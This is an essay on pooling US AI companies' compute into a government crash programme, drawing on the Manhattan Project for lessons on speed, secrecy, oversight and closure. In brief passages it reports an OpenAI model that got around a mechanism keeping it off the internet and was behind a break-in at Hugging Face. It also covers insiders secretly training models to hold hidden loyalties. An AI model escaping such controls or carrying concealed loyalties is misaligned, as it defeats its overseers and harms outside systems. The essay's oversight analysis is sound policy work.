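Growth in AI computing power may be slowing. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also see some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

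Better methods shorten the lead. Epoch AI reports that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. If it falls threefold a year while a company's chip capacity grows 4.6-fold, the company's effective compute grows 13.8-fold. The company would match the pooled project's capability in about five months rather than nine. The table gives the lead in months for several values of *k*.

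| Pooling multiplies compute by | Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Compute grows 4.6-fold a year | Compute grows 4.6-fold and methods improve threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 4.5 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 |

A merger would also pool methods, which might save a little more time. If a partner brings an independent method that cuts compute needs by 20%, that is equivalent to having 25% more chips. With three times the chips, *k* rises from 3 to 3.75, and the lead in the last column grows from five months to six.

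The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of public money. If public money raised the whole industry's spending by a sixth, and every extra dollar bought extra chips, the industry would reach a given level of compute between one and two months sooner.

### Subtracting the delay

Each month a programme loses to reorganisation shortens its lead by a month. With *k* = 3 and *g* = 4.6, it breaks even if it loses 8.6 months. If it loses three months, it is 5.6 months ahead of where the leading company would otherwise have been, but if it loses ten, it is more than a month behind. A programme that loses a year must multiply compute by a full year's growth, 4.6 times in this example, to break even.

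At its 2020 pace, the legal process would take 262 days, or 8.6 months, which is as long as the entire saving. The companies would lose that saving if they did nothing until the process ended, but they would lose very little if each kept training its own models in the meantime. They would lose more time later, when researchers have to learn one another's code and move it to unfamiliar chips. A team that works at half speed for eight months loses four months of work.

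A planner should therefore estimate how much progress the companies would give up, as well as how long the merger would take. A merged team might need about a year to produce its first model, but the companies would have spent part of that year training a model anyway. If half the year is a real loss, pooling has to multiply compute by at least 2.1 to make up for it when compute grows 4.6-fold a year, or by 1.6 when it grows 2.6-fold. If the aim is to reach a capability sooner, and methods also improve threefold a year, the required multiple is 3.7 at the 4.6-fold growth rate.

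### Compute that customers are using

These multiples are harder to reach than they appear from the companies' total chip counts, because many of the chips are busy serving customers. Suppose the leading company has 100 units of compute and uses half of it for customers. Two partners have 60 and 40 units, and each uses three-quarters for customers. If all three keep serving their customers as before, they have 75 units for the project, compared with the leader's 50, even though their combined total of 200 is twice the leader's. So *k* is 1.5, and at 4.6-fold growth the lead is about three months.

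The government could ask all three to halve their service to customers. That would free 137.5 units, raise *k* to 2.75 and extend the lead to eight months. However, the leading company could halve its own service without merging, which would give it 75 units. Compared with that, the merger multiplies compute by only 1.8 and saves less than five months. Someone proposing a merger should make this comparison, because otherwise the merger gets credit for time that rationing alone would save.

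Rationing would also hurt more now than a few years ago. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the text that models read and write appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process it. Customers who lost service might find little spare capacity elsewhere, and in a software emergency some of them would be the people repairing the software.

### Why three times the chips won't triple the pace

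Researchers also need time to think of an experiment, write the code, understand the result and decide what to do next. Suppose they spend 40% of a project's time waiting for chips. If tripling the number of chips cuts this waiting to a third, a 100-day project would take about 73 days, so the work would go about 36% faster. With unlimited chips, it would still take 60 days.

Some experiments also have to happen in order. Berg and Ho warn that a very large jump in scale usually requires trial runs at intermediate sizes, to find faults before they become expensive. They suggest this may be partly why the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and needed much more human effort. A project that tried to scale up 200-fold from Astra would need several such trial runs.

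One good reason to expect more from a big pool of chips is that many past improvements helped more when a model trained on more compute, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out. Tom Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text might give a 10% gain in efficiency in a small run and a fourfold gain in a run 100,000 times larger. A pooled project would have enough chips to properly test such a method, which researchers with few chips could easily dismiss.

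### One run across several sites

Pooled chips would be spread across many sites, which matters most for a single large training run. Usually, each group of chips works through its own share of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results, and every chip needs the combined update before it starts the next step, so one slow site can hold up all the others.

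The main difficulty in training a model across several sites is the amount of data they must exchange. For a model with a trillion weights, this might be about two terabytes after each step. A link that carries a terabit a second would take 16 seconds to send that much, perhaps as long as the step itself. Engineers can lay more fibre, compress the updates, or let sites work separately for a while before combining their results. Each option costs money or makes training somewhat less efficient. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres, so training across sites works, but Google owned all the centres and used one type of chip.

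Adding sites also brings diminishing returns. The steps of a training run have to happen in sequence, so extra chips help mainly by allowing a larger batch at each step. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch hardly improves the update.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across sites. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Distant sites can produce attempts independently and send back only the results, as long as they receive updated weights fairly often. Experiments and searches for software flaws are easier still, because each job can run at one site without waiting for the rest. Scattered chips are therefore much more useful for thousands of separate jobs than for one very large training run.

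### Shortages that an order can't end

A priority order moves a programme to the front of the queue but doesn't make the factory faster. New chip factories take years to build, and even a working one needs several months to turn a wafer into chips. The chips also need memory and packaging, which are scarce. The government could take chips that were about to go to other buyers, and a programme lasting a few months would have few other sources.

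Electrical equipment can take longer to obtain. American buyers have recently waited two years or more for large power transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a data centre. Manufacturers build many of them to order and need special steel and experienced workers. Utilities use the same transformers to replace ones that fail, so taking them for an AI programme could leave other people without electricity. Large gas turbines also have long waiting lists.

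Before a utility gives a grid connection to a site that uses as much power as a city, its engineers have to check that the lines and substations can carry the load, and often have to build new ones. Officials can shorten the paperwork and settle land disputes, but construction still takes time. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch AI finding that power plants above 3 GW take around five years to build. They hope government backing would shorten this, and point to Egypt, which built gas plants on a huge scale unusually quickly, though it still took more than two years.

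xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally have been fast. But a company rushing to build one site can look for a spare factory building, portable generators and chips already on order. A national programme that needed dozens of sites would soon run out of these resources. If a capability has to be ready within a year, most of its chips and power will have to come from data centres that already exist or are nearly finished.

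### Faster progress in 2026

No one was pooling computing when OpenAI's models began to improve much faster on one basic measure, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to what actually comes next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of these losses in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), although he knew it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The losses were measured on OpenAI code that the company kept out of the training material.

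overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

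METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the scores. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by 0.156 a year, so one year of improvement at the new rate would have taken about seven years at the old one.

The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so this does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that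 period came from later stages of training. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

Two broader capability indices show no matching break for OpenAI. METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

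The acceleration may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the LessWrong forum argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, using chips it had not been able to use before. Another LessWrong writer, on the page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), notes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The writer thinks both changes may reflect the same advance in reinforcement learning reaching the two companies at different times.

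If gw is right, OpenAI gained more from fixing its methods than it would have from borrowing a competitor's chips. This weakens the case for pooling only compute and gives some support to pooling methods, since a company that had already solved OpenAI's problem might have saved it many months. But that company would have had little reason to share its solution. If the faster progress continues, each month lost to a merger will also set the companies back further. And if the compute needed for a given capability now falls tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lead from tripling the chips shrinks from five months to about three and a half.

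### When AI does the research

AI already does a growing part of this work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's coding system contributed ideas to pretraining.

Automated research could make pooling more valuable. A company can't quickly triple its human researchers, but if AI agents do the research, three times the chips can run three times as many agents. Writing code and interpreting results would also take less time, so the pace of research would depend more directly on compute. The project would still have to divide its chips' time between running the agents and running their experiments, and some experiments would have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

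Much depends on a ratio that Davidson calls *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above one, AI improves its own methods fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, even with a fixed stock of chips. In Davidson's illustrative curves, progress then speeds up sharply between five and eight months after AI takes over the research. If *r* is below one, progress slows. Companies may overestimate *r* because some improvements look large only when compute is growing too. Davidson guesses the error is small. In his hypothetical example, a measured gain of about threefold falls to 2.5-fold once he holds compute constant.

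If *r* is above one, the formula for the time saved no longer holds, because an early lead could grow instead of staying the same. A few months would then matter enormously, as supporters of a merger could reasonably argue, but a company could start such an acceleration with its own chips, without waiting for a partner. If the acceleration took five to eight months, it could be over before a merged team had settled on common software. Officials would therefore need to have a merged programme working before the acceleration began, and they would have to create it without knowing whether *r* was above one.

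For that reason, automated research probably weakens the argument for merging to gain speed. It gives more support to the argument about control. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to help companies agree on common limits, which none would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks a limit on pretraining alone would have serious drawbacks, but agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Both scientists are looking for a safe way to limit the pace of progress, and officials who proposed pooling their companies' chips to go faster would be offering to increase it.

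## Keeping secrets while keeping oversight

Overseers need to know what is happening inside a project to slow it down at the right moment. A crash programme on AI would probably be partly secret, so its planners would have to decide which outsiders may see the work and what those people can do if they object. The Manhattan Project's managers gave little thought to either question. They hid the bomb from nearly all of Congress and the vice president, as well as from Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies still learned how to build one.

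### Whom wartime secrecy kept out

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what their task required. At Y-12, young women just out of school turned knobs to keep a needle in the right place, and most learned only after Hiroshima that they had been separating uranium. Los Alamos was the main exception. Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists be free to discuss their problems with one another, and Groves gave in, but fenced the site and had censors read their letters.

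The secrecy seems to have worked against the enemy. Historians have found no sign that German spies learned anything important about the project. But Groves's list of reasons for secrecy also included keeping knowledge from people who might interfere with the work, and he counted Congress among them.

Compartmentalisation slowed the project and nearly killed people. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium, dissolved in water, in amounts that might have started a chain reaction. The Army had not wanted the staff to know how much uranium a bomb needed, and nobody had told them that water makes a much smaller amount dangerous. Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger, and the engineers had to change their plans for the plant.

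Feynman also ran a group of soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines at Los Alamos. He recalled that they finished three problems in nine months before security officers let him explain what the numbers were for, and nine problems in three months afterwards. That is a ninefold increase in speed, but the group had also found better ways to organise the work, and he was recalling this decades later.

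Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds he could spend at his discretion. When the costs exceeded those funds, the Army hid its requests inside larger items in the war budget. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and the Army's chief of staff told three leaders of the House what the money was for, and in June they told a few senators. These legislators got the money approved without explaining its purpose to their colleagues.

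Senator Harry Truman was not among them, although he led a committee that looked for waste in war spending. When his investigators started asking about Hanford in June 1943, Stimson told him by telephone that it was part of a very important secret project, and Truman called them off. He tried again in March 1944, but Stimson refused to let anyone in. Truman still knew almost nothing about the project as vice president. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after Roosevelt died and he became president, and 103 days before Hiroshima. One or two investigators with security clearance could have examined Hanford's contracts and unusually high staff turnover without learning how a bomb works.

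Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed descriptions of the implosion bomb. Groves had let the British vouch for their own scientists. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets from the laboratory. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

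All three men worked at the laboratory where people talked most freely, but that doesn't necessarily prove Groves right. Los Alamos had only a year to make implosion work, and it's hard to see how the scientists could have done it without talking to one another. They probably accepted a greater risk of spying in exchange for an earlier bomb, whether or not anyone said so at the time.

### What an AI programme has to guard

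An AI programme's most portable secret would be its model weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief with enough chips could run the copy immediately. The file's size also helps defenders, because they can limit how much data leaves the building over the network. If the data centre's equipment allowed only ten gigabytes out a day, copying two terabytes would take 200 days. The limit would also hinder people with a good reason to move data, and it wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

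Research methods are much harder to protect, because people carry them in their heads. A researcher could save a competitor months by mentioning over dinner which of two approaches had failed. Compartmentalisation would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the benefit of a merged project, which would exist largely so that researchers could learn one another's methods.

Software repair has an easier problem, because each flaw on the programme's list has to stay secret only until operators have installed the fix.

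Aschenbrenner plausibly claims that companies can't keep out a foreign state's spies on their own. Criminal gangs usually want money and move on if a target is too difficult, but an intelligence service can spend years on one target, place or recruit an employee, threaten that employee's relatives, or tamper with equipment before the company receives it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop states from stealing model weights. A government can vet staff, warn companies about particular spies, and send its own hackers to test the companies' defences.

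*America's Superintelligence Project* makes the same case more forcefully. It states that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Some of its informants alleged that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and one repeated a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". It draws on more than 100 interviews, but most of the informants are anonymous and the published version blacks out some passages, so outsiders can't check the worst claims.

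The cases it cites from public records are serious but narrower. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets, and hackers working for China obtained a key that gave them access to private data on Microsoft's cloud. These cases show that China wants such information and sometimes gets it, but they don't show that China has every company's best model.

One former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives understood the danger but neglected it because strong security would slow them down in the race. If that is right, the most useful thing a government could do is impose the same security rules on every company so that none falls behind by following them, and this wouldn't require a merger.

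Governments also have their secrets stolen. Fuchs spied from inside a military project. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of secrets from the NSA. Two years later, officials disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office, including security clearance forms.

Good security is also slow to build. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends a new data centre with protection designed in from the start, and warns that many of the necessary measures will take months or years. A programme due within a year would have to use existing data centres, with Chinese-made components that the paper identifies as a risk, so it probably could not be well protected.

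### One target or several

People often assume that one large project would be easier to protect than several companies. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing their model weights to a spy within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If a merged project also had a 20% risk, a spy who wanted any frontier model would be much less likely to get one.

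But a spy who got into the merged project would take all three companies' secrets. If each separate company has a 20% chance of being infiltrated, the three together would lose 0.6 of a company's secrets on average. A merged project with the same 20% chance would lose three companies' secrets at once, so its average loss is also 0.6. On this measure, the merger helps only if it makes each secret less likely to be stolen.

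Merging the companies might make their secrets less secure. If 200 people at each of three companies know that company's most valuable methods, then after a merger in which everyone learns everything, 600 people could give away all three companies' methods. Better background checks and guards might make up for this, but, as Forethought pointed out, the government could also help separate companies. Security therefore looks like a weak reason to merge, unless the companies refuse to accept common rules or the government has only enough trained staff to protect one site.

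### The request to pause code-breaking research

The government has reportedly tried something closer to Groves's approach. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

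VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed such reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

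The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives people time to replace the affected system. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

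Both positions are reasonable. If a rival country is a year behind, stealing unfinished work from a company's computers may be its quickest way to catch up. If the rival is only a month behind, a pause mainly delays the defenders. An outsider can't tell which is true, and a company competing with other laboratories might not be the best judge either.

The NSA's two jobs can conflict when it reviews models, though. It protects American communications but also breaks into other countries', so it may prefer to keep some weaknesses secret. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves. These reviews may well have prevented harm. But an informal request leaves a company with no formal decision to appeal,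 and members of Congress can't question a request they don't know about.

### Who could misuse a single project

Someone who wants to misuse a government usually needs thousands of people to go along. Soldiers have to obey, clerks have to process orders, and engineers have to keep the computers running. Any of them may refuse, work slowly or call a journalist. If leaders had AI far better than anyone else's, copies of a model could search messages, write software and plan operations, and whoever instructed the model would need only a few human helpers.

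That group might consist of officials or executives. Officials would formally command a single project, but they would rely on the executives and researchers who understood the system and could choose what to show them. A few insiders might also secretly train the model to favour them, which Forethought considers among the worst dangers. If the project then used that model to help train the next one, the hidden loyalty could carry over, and the people checking the new model might have no reason to suspect it.

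*America's Superintelligence Project* calls for safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is a poor model for this because it guards against disobedient subordinates far better than against a reckless leader. Two officers have to act together to launch a missile, which prevents one of them from starting a war alone, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's approval.

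A stronger version would divide authority between people who do not answer to the same boss. For example, copying the weights might require one key from the project's director and another from an official appointed by Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance, proposes a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before it trained a new model or gave an existing one more permissions. Congress would have to make the board's decisions legally binding, or the director could ignore them.

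The board would also need timely information. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report about every three months, whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more chips) has grown by a set amount. In 2025 OpenAI's rules called for new tests at each doubling, Anthropic's at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 13.8-fold a year, as in the earlier example of pooled computing, those increases take about three, six and eight months. A nine-month programme that copied Google DeepMind's threshold might run its first full set of tests just before it finished.

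Urgent warnings need a faster route. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC to get critical intelligence to the president, and within a year it had cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI programme could copy this, but it should send each warning to the director, the board and the people measuring the risks at the same time, because a director who got it first might be tempted to wait for a second test.

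Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to agree in advance on results that would halt development, and to let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make the case that it was safe. That is harder than showing that nobody has proved it dangerous, and a director in a hurry would probably resist it.

### Outside testers, inspectors, courts and Congress

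Outside safety testers can find faults that the project's own staff have missed or would rather not mention. In a secret project they would need security clearances, and the director must not be able to revoke them because of an unwelcome result. They would also need the right to report to someone outside the project, since they could not publish their findings.

Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. An inspector general with a few AI specialists could check who had copied the weights and whether the test results in the director's reports matched the original records. But presidents have removed inspectors general, including about 17 whom President Trump dismissed in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general could therefore be a reasonable check on the director, but would be a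 weak check on a president who can remove them.

Courts are more independent but slow. Anthropic won its case in San Francisco six months after the Pentagon's warning. That was quick for such litigation, but a crash programme might be nearly over by then. Judges can also hear cases in secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers requests to spy on people inside the United States, rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders point out that officials often withdrew or rewrote weak requests first. But for most of that time the judges heard only the government's side. A court for an AI programme should have a lawyer with security clearance to argue against the government's requests.

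Congress controls the money, so it can stop a programme if enough members know about it. For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets a president inform only eight congressional leaders, who generally can't discuss it with their staff. That is not much better than the arrangement of 1944. It would be more useful to inform the full intelligence and appropriations committees and let them hire several people who have trained large models, because politicians without technical help may not know what to ask.

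### Scientists who objected in 1945

Staff are the people most likely to notice a problem early, and in 1945 some of them tried to raise concerns. The physicist James Franck had joined the Chicago laboratory on the understanding that he could give his views to someone at the highest level before the United States used a bomb. On 11 June he and six colleagues, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, completed what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust and start an arms race, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

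Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, so he left it with an assistant. In a covering note, the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, complained that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. On 1 June, Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Its panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

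Szilard, who had helped start the effort with Einstein's letter, then wrote a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, asked him not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists at Chicago signed it, and Szilard sent it through official channels, as the rules required. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy a week later, and Groves kept it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was on his way home from a conference in Germany and almost certainly never saw it.

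When Compton had 150 Chicago scientists polled in July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15% favoured whatever use was most effective militarily. Truman might have read the petition and gone ahead even if it had come through a proper channel. But Groves, whose project would have suffered from a delay, should not have decided when Truman received it.

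AI researchers have had similar trouble. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares rather than sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

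Having a channel does not guarantee that anyone will listen. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them. A representative would speak for the person complaining, who could stay anonymous. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, even if no one had broken a rule.

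In a joint programme, the law would have to protect borrowed employees from their own companies as well as from the government. It should also require the board to answer each serious objection within, say, five working days, so that a manager could not defeat an objection by ignoring it.

### The checks that exist in December 2026

The main federal arrangement is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have independent board members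 oversee the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading laboratories already had some of these controls, but that the controls sometimes failed. The OpenAI model behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

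A White House task force has since added dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The promise about board committees is softer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

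These deadlines are short, and an auditor with real access could find out a lot. But each company hires its own auditor, and Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres a joint programme would probably need, did not sign the Accord. The Accord also assumes that each company has its own board. In a joint programme, an engineer from one company might run another company's model on a third company's chips, and it would be unclear whose committee was responsible.

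Critics wanted more even before the signing. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition warned that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws three states have already passed.

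| Check | Who examines the models | What they can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company's own team, auditor and board committee | Whatever the company lets them do | In force, but voluntary |
| NSA examination | The NSA | Reportedly slow an unreleased model | Informal and mostly secret |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mainly the companies, which must disclose safety plans and incidents | Make problems visible to state officials | Enacted |
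| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Give the regulator grounds to block a model, without binding federal standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Help decide whether a model gets the approval it needs for release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Test models before even internal use, and help enforce federal standards | Discussion draft |

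The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a crash programme would need. It would let officials limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, require human oversight of automated research, and make developers liable for harm to others from unintended model behaviour. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, so a programme that began next spring could finish before they applied.

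All three proposals deal mainly with companies. If the president ordered a single project, a regulator in the Commerce Department would be checking its own boss's work. State laws might not help, because states generally can't regulate federal activities. The task force would also lack independence, because its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and oversees the NSA and other agencies that might be the project's first customers. A law authorising a joint programme would need to give it its own board and inspector, both answerable to Congress.

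### Closing the programme

In August 1945 nobody had decided what would happen to the Manhattan Project after the war. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on a new atomic commission and punished leaks severely. Many scientists disliked both ideas, and this time they could object openly. They lobbied Congress, spoke to newspapers and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947. Groves had to keep the project running for more than 16 months after Hiroshima without a clear plan, while many of his best scientists went back to their universities.

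Under the Act, five civilians confirmed by the Senate ran the commission. The armed forces got a liaison committee, which could take a disagreement to their civilian chiefs and ultimately to the president. A committee of nine senators and nine representatives had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed", a phrase an AI law could copy. That right was a great improvement on Stimson's private talks with a few leaders.

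The secrecy rules are a worse model. The Act treated almost all information about making atomic weapons and their materials as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone with no connection to the government. Congress relaxed these rules in 1954 but kept the principle, which still applies 80 years after the Act. A similar rule for AI would cover methods that thousands of people use in ordinary products. Instead, each secret in an AI programme should have an expiry date, and an official who wants to extend it should have to give a reason.

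The 1946 Act also kept nearly everything in government hands, and companies could not own reactors until 1954. AI companies would be unlikely to join on those terms. Engineers on loan from them should go back on an agreed date, and cloud providers should get their chips back so that displaced customers can return. Competitors cannot unlearn the methods they are shown, so a contract would have to settle payment for those methods before the sharing began.

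A jointly trained model would be the hardest thing to divide. The companies might each get a copy, the government might keep the only one for a stated purpose, or technicians might destroy every copy while an inspector watches. The participants should choose before training starts, because once the model exists, its value will make them all less willing to compromise. If the model proved more dangerous than expected, the board should be able to override the choice and keep it locked up.

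A software programme would leave behind a list of unrepaired flaws. Intelligence agencies might want the list, but companies would stop reporting flaws if they suspected that the NSA would use their reports to break into other people's computers. The law should allow the list to be used only for repairs, and require officials to give it to whoever continues the work and delete all other copies.

Emergency powers should lapse by default. Congress could authorise the programme for nine months, allow one extension by recorded vote, and cut off the money automatically after that. Permanent bodies are much harder to close. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and although critics complained about this conflict for years, Congress did not vote to abolish the commission until 1974.

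## Anticipating how other countries will respond

A programme is harder to close on time if officials believe a rival country is still running one. The Manhattan Project started as a race with Germany and continued after its managers learned that Germany was not competing. It then helped start a real race with the Soviet Union.

### A race Germany had already left

In 1941 the Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany controlled uranium mines and Norway's heavy-water plant, and nobody in London or Washington knew how far its physicists had got. But in June 1942 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. From then on Germany paid only for modest research on a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction.

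Groves sent an intelligence team, codenamed Alsos, to follow the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a German physicist had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Trinity test was still almost eight months away, but Groves did not slow down. The war with Japan continued, and his factories were nearly finished.

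Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos in December 1944, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit on grounds of conscience. At his superior's request, he hid this reason from colleagues and told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. In 1985 he recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This account relies on one man's memory 41 years later, but it is consistent with Groves's 1954 testimony that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

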